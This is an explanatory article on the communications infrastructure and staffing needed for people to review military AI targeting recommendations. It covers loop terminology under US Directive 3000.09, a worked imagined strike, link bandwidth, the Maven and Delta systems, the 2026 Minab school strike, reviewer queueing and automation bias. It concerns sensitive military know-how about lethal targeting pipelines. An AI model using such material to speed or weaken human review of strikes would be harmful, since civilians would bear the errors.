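# Command and control infrastructure for human review of military AI recommendations

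## What C4I is and what it means to keep a human in the loop

Command, control, communications, computers and intelligence (C4I) refers to the people, networks, software and data through which commanders direct a military force. It includes the radio on a soldier's back, the satellite link to headquarters, the map on the screen there, the analysts who keep the map current and the officer who looks at it and gives an order. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999), a review that the US Congress called for, describes C4I systems by their purpose, which is to help commanders exercise command and control.

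Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in their C4I systems. Some programs search images for targets, and others propose what to do about them. Many militaries promise that a person will approve the result before anyone uses force. Keeping that promise depends as much on the C4I system as on the person, because reviewers can judge only the information the system delivers to them, and their refusal must arrive in time to stop the attack.

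"Command" and "control" are often run together as "C2", but they are different things. *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, starts from the NATO definitions. Command is the authority vested in an individual to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is a commander's narrower authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, and includes responsibility for implementing orders. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Australian doctrine, which describes a commander as someone who has responsibility, authority and accountability, and whose job is to decide and lead. Approving a strike is therefore an act of command, while carrying it out on the right target at the right time is mostly control. Software can take over much of the control without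 anyone intending to hand over command.

Authors lengthen the abbreviation as they add functions. Black and colleagues list C2, C3I, C4ISR (which adds surveillance and reconnaissance) and so on up to C6I. They report that specialists disagree about what C2 covers, and themselves treat it as a "socio-technical system" that includes people and organisation as well as equipment. On that view, an absent reviewer is a C4I failure, just as a jammed radio is.

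### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. Some military AI describes the situation without recommending anything. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a program that merges many sensor feeds into one picture for the commander. That picture will still affect what the commander decides.

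More than 300 Pentagon projects use AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article covers an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, which surveyed officials on ten of these projects. The ten include tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations.

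Decision-support software differs from an autonomous weapon in that it produces information, which a person may ignore, rather than force. The same detection algorithm could be part of either, depending on whether it is connected to a screen or to a warhead with nobody in between.

US policy treats the two differently. The main document, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". The directive lists cueing targets to an operator and prioritising selected targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. But if a headquarters computer that is not part of any weapon performs the same functions, on a plain reading the directive does not cover them. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), it is unclear where AI that proposes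 courses of action to commanders would fall.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves that particular use. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. With a human *out of* the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without a person approving the attack or watching to stop it.

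The directive defines its own terms. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to the everyday phrases.

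| Everyday phrase | US category | What a person does before the attack | What a person can do once it is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or the specific target group | Depends on the weapon, and may be nothing |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon | Watches, and can end the engagement |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous, without that supervision | Activates the weapon | Nothing that the definition guarantees |

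The match is only rough. The directive counts an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, not as a category between the other two. The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, even though "in the loop" sounds like the closest supervision of the three. A person chooses the target, and the missile homes in on it without anyone steering it after launch.

The label also describes how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American arms company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril markets them with an operator "on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort. The same hardware could fit a different label if someone changed the procedure or a setting.

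Even the phrase "a target that an operator has selected" is not fully precise. In the Department of Defense glossary, a specific target group is a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. So a commander cannot "select" all enemy armour and call the weapon semi-autonomous. The definition is less helpful when a selection becomes outdated before the weapon reaches the target. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

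US policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials often speak as if it did. Horowitz (2025), whose office wrote the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive deliberately omits the phrase. It requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the setting.

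Horowitz uses the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can follow, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, and it engages them by itself. Nobody approves each burst, but a commander has authorised the system and an operator has chosen when to switch it over, which Horowitz counts as human judgment. He would drop phrases like "human in the loop" because they suggest a continuous oversight that even ordinary guided missiles lack. He acknowledges one exception, nuclear weapons, for which the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop.

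Horowitz is right about the text of the directive, but he wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, and readers may discount his advice on vocabulary for that reason. "Human in the loop" is still a useful name for one specific arrangement, in which a person approves each use of force. A military that promises this has promised more than the directive requires. The directive's wording may change. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the White House had told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

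### One strike, from image to abort

An imagined case makes it easier to see what that promise involves. The times are invented.

At 10:00 a reconnaissance drone photographs a vehicle under trees beside a farm. Detection software labels the vehicle a probable rocket launcher and attaches a confidence score. At brigade headquarters, forty kilometres away, another program compares the detection with earlier reports and a list of available weapons. It recommends an attack by a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it receives a target and then dives into it. The recommendation reaches the reviewer's screen at 10:01, with the photograph and a map.

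The reviewer is an officer whom the commander has authorized to approve strikes of this kind. She compares the photograph with an older one, checks whether people live at the farm and makes sure that no friendly troops are nearby. She approves the strike at 10:04. The munition receives the approval at 10:05 and begins a flight that will end at 10:11.

At 10:09 a tractor with two people on it stops next to the launcher while the reconnaissance drone is still filming. The new image takes 20 seconds to reach the reviewer, who needs 30 seconds to notice the tractor and decide to abort. Her order takes another 10 seconds to reach the munition, arriving at 10:10. This munition can turn away until 30 seconds before impact, so it turns away.

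In the terms above, the two programs are decision support, and the munition is semi-autonomous because it attacks only the vehicle the reviewer selected. She was in the loop until 10:04. For the last minutes she was closer to being on the loop, watching an attack that would go ahead unless she stopped it.

In the story, information travels along two chains of links. The *evidence path* runs from the drone's camera through the detection software and the headquarters program to the reviewer's screen, and carries the recommendation and its supporting data. The *decision path* carries her approval, refusal or abort order back to the weapon or unit. The two paths may use different radios, and one can fail while the other works. An approval requires each path to work once, but a late abort requires both to work again when the munition is already close to the enemy.

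How well a path works depends on a few properties of its links. *Latency* is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. *Bandwidth*, in the loose sense usual here, is the amount of data a link can carry each second. Over a link that carries one megabit per second, a five-megabyte photograph takes 40 seconds to send, while a one-kilobyte approval takes less than a hundredth of a second. A link may therefore be fast enough to send a decision but much too slow to send the evidence for it. *Availability* is the share of time for which a link works at all. A link with 99 per cent availability is down for about 14 minutes a day, which is longer than the whole 11-minute imagined strike.

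In war, those minutes do not occur at random. *Contested communications* are links that an enemy, terrain or distance makes slow, intermittent or unavailable. Militaries also call these conditions DDIL (denied, degraded, intermittent or limited). The Department of Defense lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of weapon failure. Contested communications are also a leading argument for autonomous weapons. Horowitz considers such weapons increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Poor communications thus make human review harder to carry out and also make commanders want to do without it.

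### Five things the infrastructure must supply

The case worked because the reviewer had five things, and it would have failed without any one of them.

She could judge the target because she had evidence. If the screen had shown only the words "rocket launcher" and a score, she could only have accepted the software's confidence. The Department of Defense directive calls for a weapon's interface to support "informed and appropriate decisions", which requires the data behind a recommendation to reach the interface.

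She also had *time*, which is whatever remains of the deadline after both paths have taken their share:

time for review = time until the last useful moment − evidence delay − decision delay

The munition could still be diverted for 90 seconds after the tractor arrived. The image took 20 seconds to reach the officer and her abort order took 10 to reach the munition, which left her 60 seconds to decide. She used 30. If each path had 20 more seconds of latency, she would have had only 20 seconds to decide, and with the same attention and speed her order would have come 10 seconds too late.

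Her *authority* came from the commander. A technician at the next desk might have seen the same picture and reached the same view, but he would not have had the authority to approve the recommendation. The infrastructure therefore has to send the recommendation to someone entitled to decide, and find a replacement if that person is asleep, cut off or dead. Many Western forces already delegate authority through *mission command*, in which the superior states the purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to act.

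The munition needed a *trustworthy return message*, meaning an approval that came from the reviewer, referred to this vehicle and not another, and had not been altered or replayed from an earlier strike. The directive calls for designers to allow for interference with a weapon by unauthorised parties, and a forged approval would be among the worst forms of it.

Finally, she had *a way to stop* the attack, which needed a working link late in the flight and a munition that could still turn away. US definitions require the ability to stop an attack only for operator-supervised weapons. If the program had recommended a fire-and-forget missile, the strike would still have counted as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, but the reviewer could not have stopped it after seeing the tractor pull up.

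## Getting the recommendation and its evidence to the reviewer

The officer in the imagined strike could judge the launcher because a photograph reached her along with the software's label. The photograph passed through several systems between the drone's camera and her screen, and any of them could have delayed, shrunk or dropped it. Reviewers see only what arrives, so they may be unable to tell if something went missing earlier.

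### Six steps from sensor to screen

The path begins with a sensor, such as a camera, a radar or a microphone that picks up artillery fire. A sensor records one place at one moment. If the farmhouse lies outside the frame, no later step can add it. If the camera doesn't record the time of the picture, people later in the path may not be able to tell how old it is.

The recording then travels by radio, satellite link or cable, usually after software has compressed it. Compression can discard detail to save bandwidth, and that detail may distinguish a launcher from a farm trailer under a tarpaulin.

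Fusion then combines reports that appear to concern the same thing. A drone photograph, an intercepted radio signal and last week's satellite image may become one symbol on a map. Agreement between three sources is good evidence if they are independent. If an analyst looked for the radio signal because of the photograph, and interpreted the signal with the photograph in mind, the signal adds less evidence than a reviewer might assume from the symbol. The symbol can also hide the age of the satellite image.

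An AI model classifies the object and attaches a confidence score. Other software ranks the results, for instance by the importance of each target and the weapons within range, and turns them into recommendations. Ranking affects reviewers largely by placing some candidates so low that few reviewers will ever look at them. The screen displays some of this material, and the rest is behind a menu or on a server elsewhere.

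The order of these steps varies. The model may run on the drone, before the data is transmitted. A list of fixed targets, such as bases and bridges, may start from a database record instead of a new image, in which case the sensor collected the data months or years earlier.

### Maven and Delta

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg designated it a program of record, meaning an established programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the decision effectively made Maven the core of the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services.

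Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It comes after the first intelligence inputs and before the later stages of review in the sequence that leads to a strike. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for them.

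Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes users planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes. Maven also takes in some data from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. These accounts describe what people do with Maven better than what it shows them, and leave open whether the date of an image, a confidence score or an analyst's doubts appear beside a proposed target.

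Ukraine's Delta, by contrast, grew from the front line upwards. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas and added functions as the war made them necessary. CSIS lists its inputs as reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors, electronic-warfare feeds, allied intelligence and reports that civilians submit through chatbots. These sources are not equally reliable, so a useful map has to record where each mark came from.

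Delta can stream live video with AI analysis, and it helps users tell friend from foe, keep drones out of each other's way and exchange secure messages. In a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a small drone, according to CSIS, a pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to engage. CSIS does not describe the layout of the screen, but where the video gets through, the commander can look at the target itself and not just a symbol for it. CSIS praises Delta as part of its case that the United States should build something similar.

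The two systems can fail in different ways. Delta's video gives a commander fresh evidence, but only if the link from the front can carry it. A headquarters planning strikes on fixed sites may have excellent links but pass along a record that nobody has corrected for years.

### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

A reviewer needs a reason to reject a recommendation. Unless she knows something the software does not take into account, that reason has to come from the material in front of her.

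The reviewer needs the source image and its date. *Provenance* is the record of where information came from and what people or software have done to it since. A target based on several sources needs a date for each one, because they become outdated at different rates. A truck can drive away within minutes, while a building may keep the same purpose for decades before becoming a clinic.

Alternative readings give the reviewer a starting point for checking the recommendation. If the model assigns 0.55 to "launcher" and 0.40 to "grain trailer", a screen that displays only "launcher" hides the best reason for a second look. The screen should also show any doubts that human analysts have recorded.

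A confidence score helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning it matches how often the model is right. Of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9, about 900 should be correct. If only 600 are, the score overstates the model's accuracy by half. A model may be well calibrated in tests on desert images but overconfident about farms under snow or decoys built to fool it. Even a perfectly calibrated score may apply only to what the image shows, not to what is there now. Software could correctly give a score of 0.99 to a naval base in an old photograph, even though the building is now a school.

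Reviewers should know which version of the model produced the score, because an update can change the kinds of mistakes it makes. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this "version drift" and list it as one way a commercial supplier can influence military decisions without formal authority. An officer who has learned that the software confuses grain trailers with launchers needs to know when that experience is out of date.

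Last, the reviewer needs the no-strike list, which identifies places the force must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. This list should not depend on the same record as the target. In the United States, a database from the 1980s called MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). If an entry wrongly describes a school as a naval facility, comparing the lists may not reveal the mistake, because both can repeat it.

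### What fits through a thin link

Most of that material takes up far more bandwidth than the recommendation does. The sending time is the size of the message in bits divided by the rate of the link, and a byte is eight bits. A link of 10 kilobits per second, which might be all that a weak or shared radio channel offers, gives these results:

| Message | Size | Sending time at 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
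| Target report with type, position, time and score | 100 bytes | 0.08 seconds |
| Small compressed photograph | 100 kilobytes | 80 seconds |
| Detailed photograph | 5 megabytes | About 67 minutes |
| One second of live video at 5 Mbit/s | 625 kilobytes | 500 seconds |

Live video is impossible, since each second of it takes more than eight minutes to send. The other figures are best cases, because error correction, repeated messages and other users all reduce the available data rate.

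Even the small photograph takes a thousand times longer to arrive than the report. If the software displays each message as it comes in, the reviewer will have the words "rocket launcher" and a score for 80 seconds before she has anything to check them against. Ten reports take less than a second to send, while their photographs take more than 13 minutes. A link this slow therefore delivers the recommendation before its evidence, and an officer in a hurry may approve it without waiting for the photograph. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions, which makes this more likely.

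The imagined strike would have ended differently on such a link, because the reviewer would have had no time to look at the photograph of the tractor. Sending it would have taken 80 of the 90 seconds in which the munition could still turn away, and sending the abort order would have taken the other 10.

Designers can reduce the gap by sending a ten-kilobyte crop of the vehicle, which takes eight seconds. Headquarters can also store older pictures of the area in advance, so that the link has to carry only the new one. The software can withhold the approval button until the photograph has arrived. This protects the review but delays every strike, including urgent ones, so some targets will escape.

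### Processing on the drone

Running the detection software on the drone saves much more bandwidth. A drone that sends ten 100-byte reports a minute needs an average of about 133 bits per second, roughly 1/37,500 of the rate for the live video. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, but nobody has fielded drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Onboard processing also helps a drone keep working when its link fails.

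The drawback is that the software on the drone now selects the reviewer's evidence. She can catch a false alarm if the drone sends a picture of it, but not something the software missed, because she receives no picture of it. A tight crop around the launcher could also leave out the tractor with two people on it, and the model may have no category for "people about to drive into the blast area". She would then be missing the most important fact, even though nothing on her screen was false.

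A drone could send a low-resolution view of the whole scene with each crop. It could also let the reviewer request a wider frame, or send occasional random frames in which the software found nothing, so that people can estimate how much the software misses. Each of these uses some of the bandwidth that on-board processing saved. Keeping the full video on the drone uses no bandwidth, but it helps only a later inquiry, and only if the drone comes back.

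### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a September report in the Los Angeles Times; other reports put the total closer to 200. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though a preliminary internal inquiry found that US forces were probably to blame. The details of what went wrong come largely from two Bloomberg investigations, which the Los Angeles Times also published. Both rely on unnamed sources because the Pentagon has not released its report.

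The best-established finding is that the target data were old. The school building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military. A wall had separated the school from the compound since sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. A 2018 image shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

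The Los Angeles Times reported in June that a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the targeting database, so the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times in later years without updating the entry. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that officers at Central Command (Centcom), the US headquarters for the Middle East, used outdated data to create the coordinates.

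The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using imagery nobody had updated in seven years. If that is right, the latest picture dated from about 2019, when the wall and the playground were already there, so its age would not fully explain the mistake. Somebody would also have had to accept the old label without checking it against the image, or use a picture even older than the report implies. Semafor was more forgiving, concluding that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones.

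Outdated entries were a familiar problem. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, according to a former senior intelligence official. Updating several thousand North Korean targets after 2017 took more than a year. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs", but the database's more automated replacement is years late and MIDB remains the authoritative source.

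Several people could have caught the error, since US procedure gives intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders a part in assessing a target. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, officers should check them against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, according to the New York Times as cited by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. US doctrine also offers commanders an optional process, called target vetting, to test the intelligence behind a target, although one former official called skipping it on the first day of a campaign "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used this process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

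Officials say specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the specialist teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that commanders had also chosen not to involve the group in planning. Nobody knows whether its members would have questioned the site. In any case, the pace left little time to reconsider targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut much of the staff work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

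Accounts of AI's role differ. According to the officials in the September Los Angeles Times article, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. All of these parties have an interest in where the blame falls, but their accounts differ less than they seem to, because relying on software for a check it does not perform is a human mistake. A prominent date on the screen might have prevented it.

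The site had been wrongly classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility before anyone used Maven on it. It went into the system with other candidates and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. It is unproven whether Maven's ranking raised its priority or people had already chosen it. The Decoder also repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but these reports do not establish that the school was one of them.

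In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that US forces had acted recklessly in failing to confirm that the building was a military objective, and that they had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead emphasised an outdated entry for a naval site. Both accounts may be true, but the public record does not reconcile them. The Pentagon's own report might, but in October officials intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

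Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps. Either check could have helped at Minab if staff had known exactly what it covered.

### Four properties of a system that people can overrule

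"The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports her argument that the person who makes the final decision may lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system. Wei and Shu likewise consider "human in the loop" too thin a safeguard, and propose four properties that a system should have:

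- *Contestability*: authorised people can reject or override the model's output without breaking the workflow.
- *Traceability*: they can see which model, version, data sources and rules shaped the output.
- *Escalation*: ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
- *Non-self-execution*: the model's output cannot directly trigger an attack or another coercive action.

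Traceability gives a reviewer much of what they need to disagree with a recommendation. Contestability adds a practical way to reject it, which a better screen cannot provide. If rejecting a target means restarting an hour of planning, while approving it takes one click, the design pushes officers towards approval.

The four proposed properties have not been tested in the field. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental, and they withhold the mechanisms of their own framework, the "Energetic Paradigm", as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot test whether it provides the properties. The paper is mainly about how a state can stay in control when it depends on a commercial AI supplier, which is a slightly different problem from the reviewer's. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use prompted the paper.

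The Minab strike suggests where the list falls short. According to published accounts, people approved the target and Maven did not launch the missiles, so the strike seems to have satisfied non-self-execution. Contestability would have been little help to reviewers who saw no reason to object. Traceability could have shown how old the entry was, but not the analyst's 2019 remark, which was in a separate system. Escalation would have depended on the trigger. A rule triggered by low confidence can miss a false record that looks unambiguous, while a rule that treats any strike near a populated area as high-consequence might have sent the site to a more senior officer.

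A force could add the age of the evidence as a separate trigger. For example, software could be set to put a building forward only after an analyst had compared its record with an image from the past six months. That rule would have required someone to look at a recent image of the school. It would also create a lot of work in countries where thousands of entries are out of date, and the force would need enough analysts to do it before a war began.

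## How many recommendations people can review, and how well

Any safeguard that relies on a person, such as a rule that sends more buildings to an analyst, works only if that person has time for the review. The officer in the imagined strike spent three minutes on the launcher, from 10:01 to 10:04, and had nothing else to do. If a second recommendation had arrived at 10:02, she would have had to delay it, rush both or ignore one.

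### Review as a queue

Queueing theory is the branch of mathematics that the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang began in 1909, when he was working out how many lines a telephone exchange needed. It applies just as well to a headquarters. Suppose that λ recommendations arrive each hour, that each review takes s hours, and that c reviewers are on duty. The arrivals bring λs hours of work every hour, and the reviewers can do c hours of it. They can keep up only if

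λs < c

If λ recommendations arrive each hour, each takes s hours to review, and c officers are reviewing them, the backlog grows without limit once λs exceeds c, at a rate of λ − c/s recommendations an hour. For example, an officer who needs three minutes for each review can handle 20 an hour. If 30 arrive each hour, the backlog reaches 60 after six hours. A new recommendation then has to wait three hours, by which time a mobile launcher has probably left.

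Staying below the limit is not enough, because recommendations arrive in bunches. If they arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait for a single reviewer as s × ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of her time that the work fills. For the officer with her three-minute reviews, the results are:

| Recommendations an hour | Share of her time | Average wait before she starts |
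|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 18 recommendations an hour to 19 more than doubles the wait, so an officer who looks fully occupied is already too busy for urgent work. In the imagined strike, the munition could be diverted for only 90 seconds after the tractor appeared, and the image of the tractor would have waited longer than that in even the shortest of these queues. Either somebody has to be free to review late changes, or the software has to interrupt the reviewer's current task.

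The model treats s as fixed, but an officer who sees the queue growing can shorten it by spending less time on each case. If 60 recommendations arrive an hour, she can keep up by spending slightly less than a minute on each. The backlog then disappears, and a commander who checks only for overdue decisions sees no problem. Overload may show up only as shorter reviews, which a force will miss if it does not record how long they take.

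### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The figure of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war comes from a fact sheet that US Central Command released on 1 March, which Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) reproduced. IANS's *US blitz hits 1,000 Iran military sites* quotes the fact sheet as saying "Targets Struck: Over 1,000". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the figure the next day, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*.

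That number counts the targets US forces hit, not AI recommendations, although later reports blurred the two. In early March, the Washington Post connected the strikes with AI in an article that The News reprinted as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). But in a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes, the Post's sources said only that Maven had suggested "hundreds of targets" during planning. By September, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 ‘난항’…11월 후속 논의* was citing the Post for the claim that US forces had used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) questions whether the chatbot had even a part in this, and describes Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other modules and does not itself recommend targets.

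The figure still gives a sense of scale. At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 167 hours. Finishing them in one day requires about seven reviewers on duty at all times, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could finish them in less than six hours.

A large headquarters can find 21 people, so the number of targets alone does not prove that the reviews were superficial. But this estimate may be too low. Defense One lists six steps in US targeting, including an intelligence staff that builds the database, a "weaponeer" who matches targets with munitions and a lawyer who advises the commander. If four people each spend ten minutes on every target, 28 people must be reviewing at any given time that day. Reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject, which are not counted among the targets struck.

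But much of the reviewing probably happened before the war. Caine said that the first day's strikes followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against "this particular target set". Spread over 30 days, 1,000 ten-minute reviews would take less than six hours a day. When review happens early, however, the evidence ages before the strike, as it did at Minab. Planners also have less time for targets they find once the fighting starts. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, or some 460 a day. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would keep about three people busy around the clock.

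The time anyone spent on a target is not public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in remarks reported by DefenseScoop that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but he did not say how long that decision takes. The Defense One article on Claude infers from Minab that the process moved faster than people could check it. That is plausible, although a slower process could also have missed the outdated record.

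### One operator, several vehicles

Supervising armed drones poses a similar problem, except that each vehicle keeps coming back for attention. Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can handle the *fan-out*. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University defined it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again:

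fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

An operator can look after ten drones if each can search for nine minutes on its own and then needs one minute of her time. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Stephen Wood used a closely related ratio, a robot's activity time divided by interaction time. They pointed out that interaction time is hard to observe because much of it is thinking, and estimated it from the number of robots that people kept busy.

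A slow link reduces the fan-out by making each interaction longer. If the operator has to send three requests in that minute, such as for a wider picture, a second angle and a change of course, and each reply takes 30 seconds to come back, the interaction takes two and a half minutes. The fan-out then drops from 10 to 4.6, so she can handle only four drones. She could turn to another drone while she waits, but would then have to remember where she was with the first. The delay also reduces neglect time, because a drone that needs help has to wait for its request to arrive. If that wait takes up one of the nine minutes, the fan-out falls to 4.2.

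Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that drones need help one at a time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell also counted the time that drones wait while the operator deals with others, reorients herself or fails to notice that one needs her. In their simulations, these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft an operator could control by up to 67 per cent, and failing to notice was the main cause. A force that uses the simple formula to decide how many drones to buy could have three times as many as its operators can supervise.

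### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Even a reviewer with enough time may approve a bad recommendation because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system and lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Their case studies include Army and Navy air defence, Tesla's Autopilot and airliners.

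*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a national-security setting. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with help from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make some of them worse reviewers. The difficulty of the task and a description of the helper as highly competent also changed people's answers. The effect of the description suggests that a supplier's briefing could affect how carefully officers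 check recommendations.

Findings about the public may not apply to officers. In May 2025, researchers ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias in the military, but that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average service member's. A survey also does not reproduce the conditions of the tenth hour of a night shift with 40 targets waiting. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) suggested that military personnel in studies may be more careful when they know that someone is watching.

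People can also give an AI's predictions too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment with civilians, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants did this mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Participants also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. This drop in effort is the more worrying result for targeting, because a wrong recommendation with a high confidence score would get the least scrutiny. However, people may try harder when lives depend on the answer.

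How much this matters depends on how often the software is wrong:

wrong targets approved = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of those that reviewers miss

If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, they approve five wrong targets. If they hurry and miss three-quarters, they approve 15. They would still be right about nearly all of the 1,000, which makes the habit of approving hard to break.

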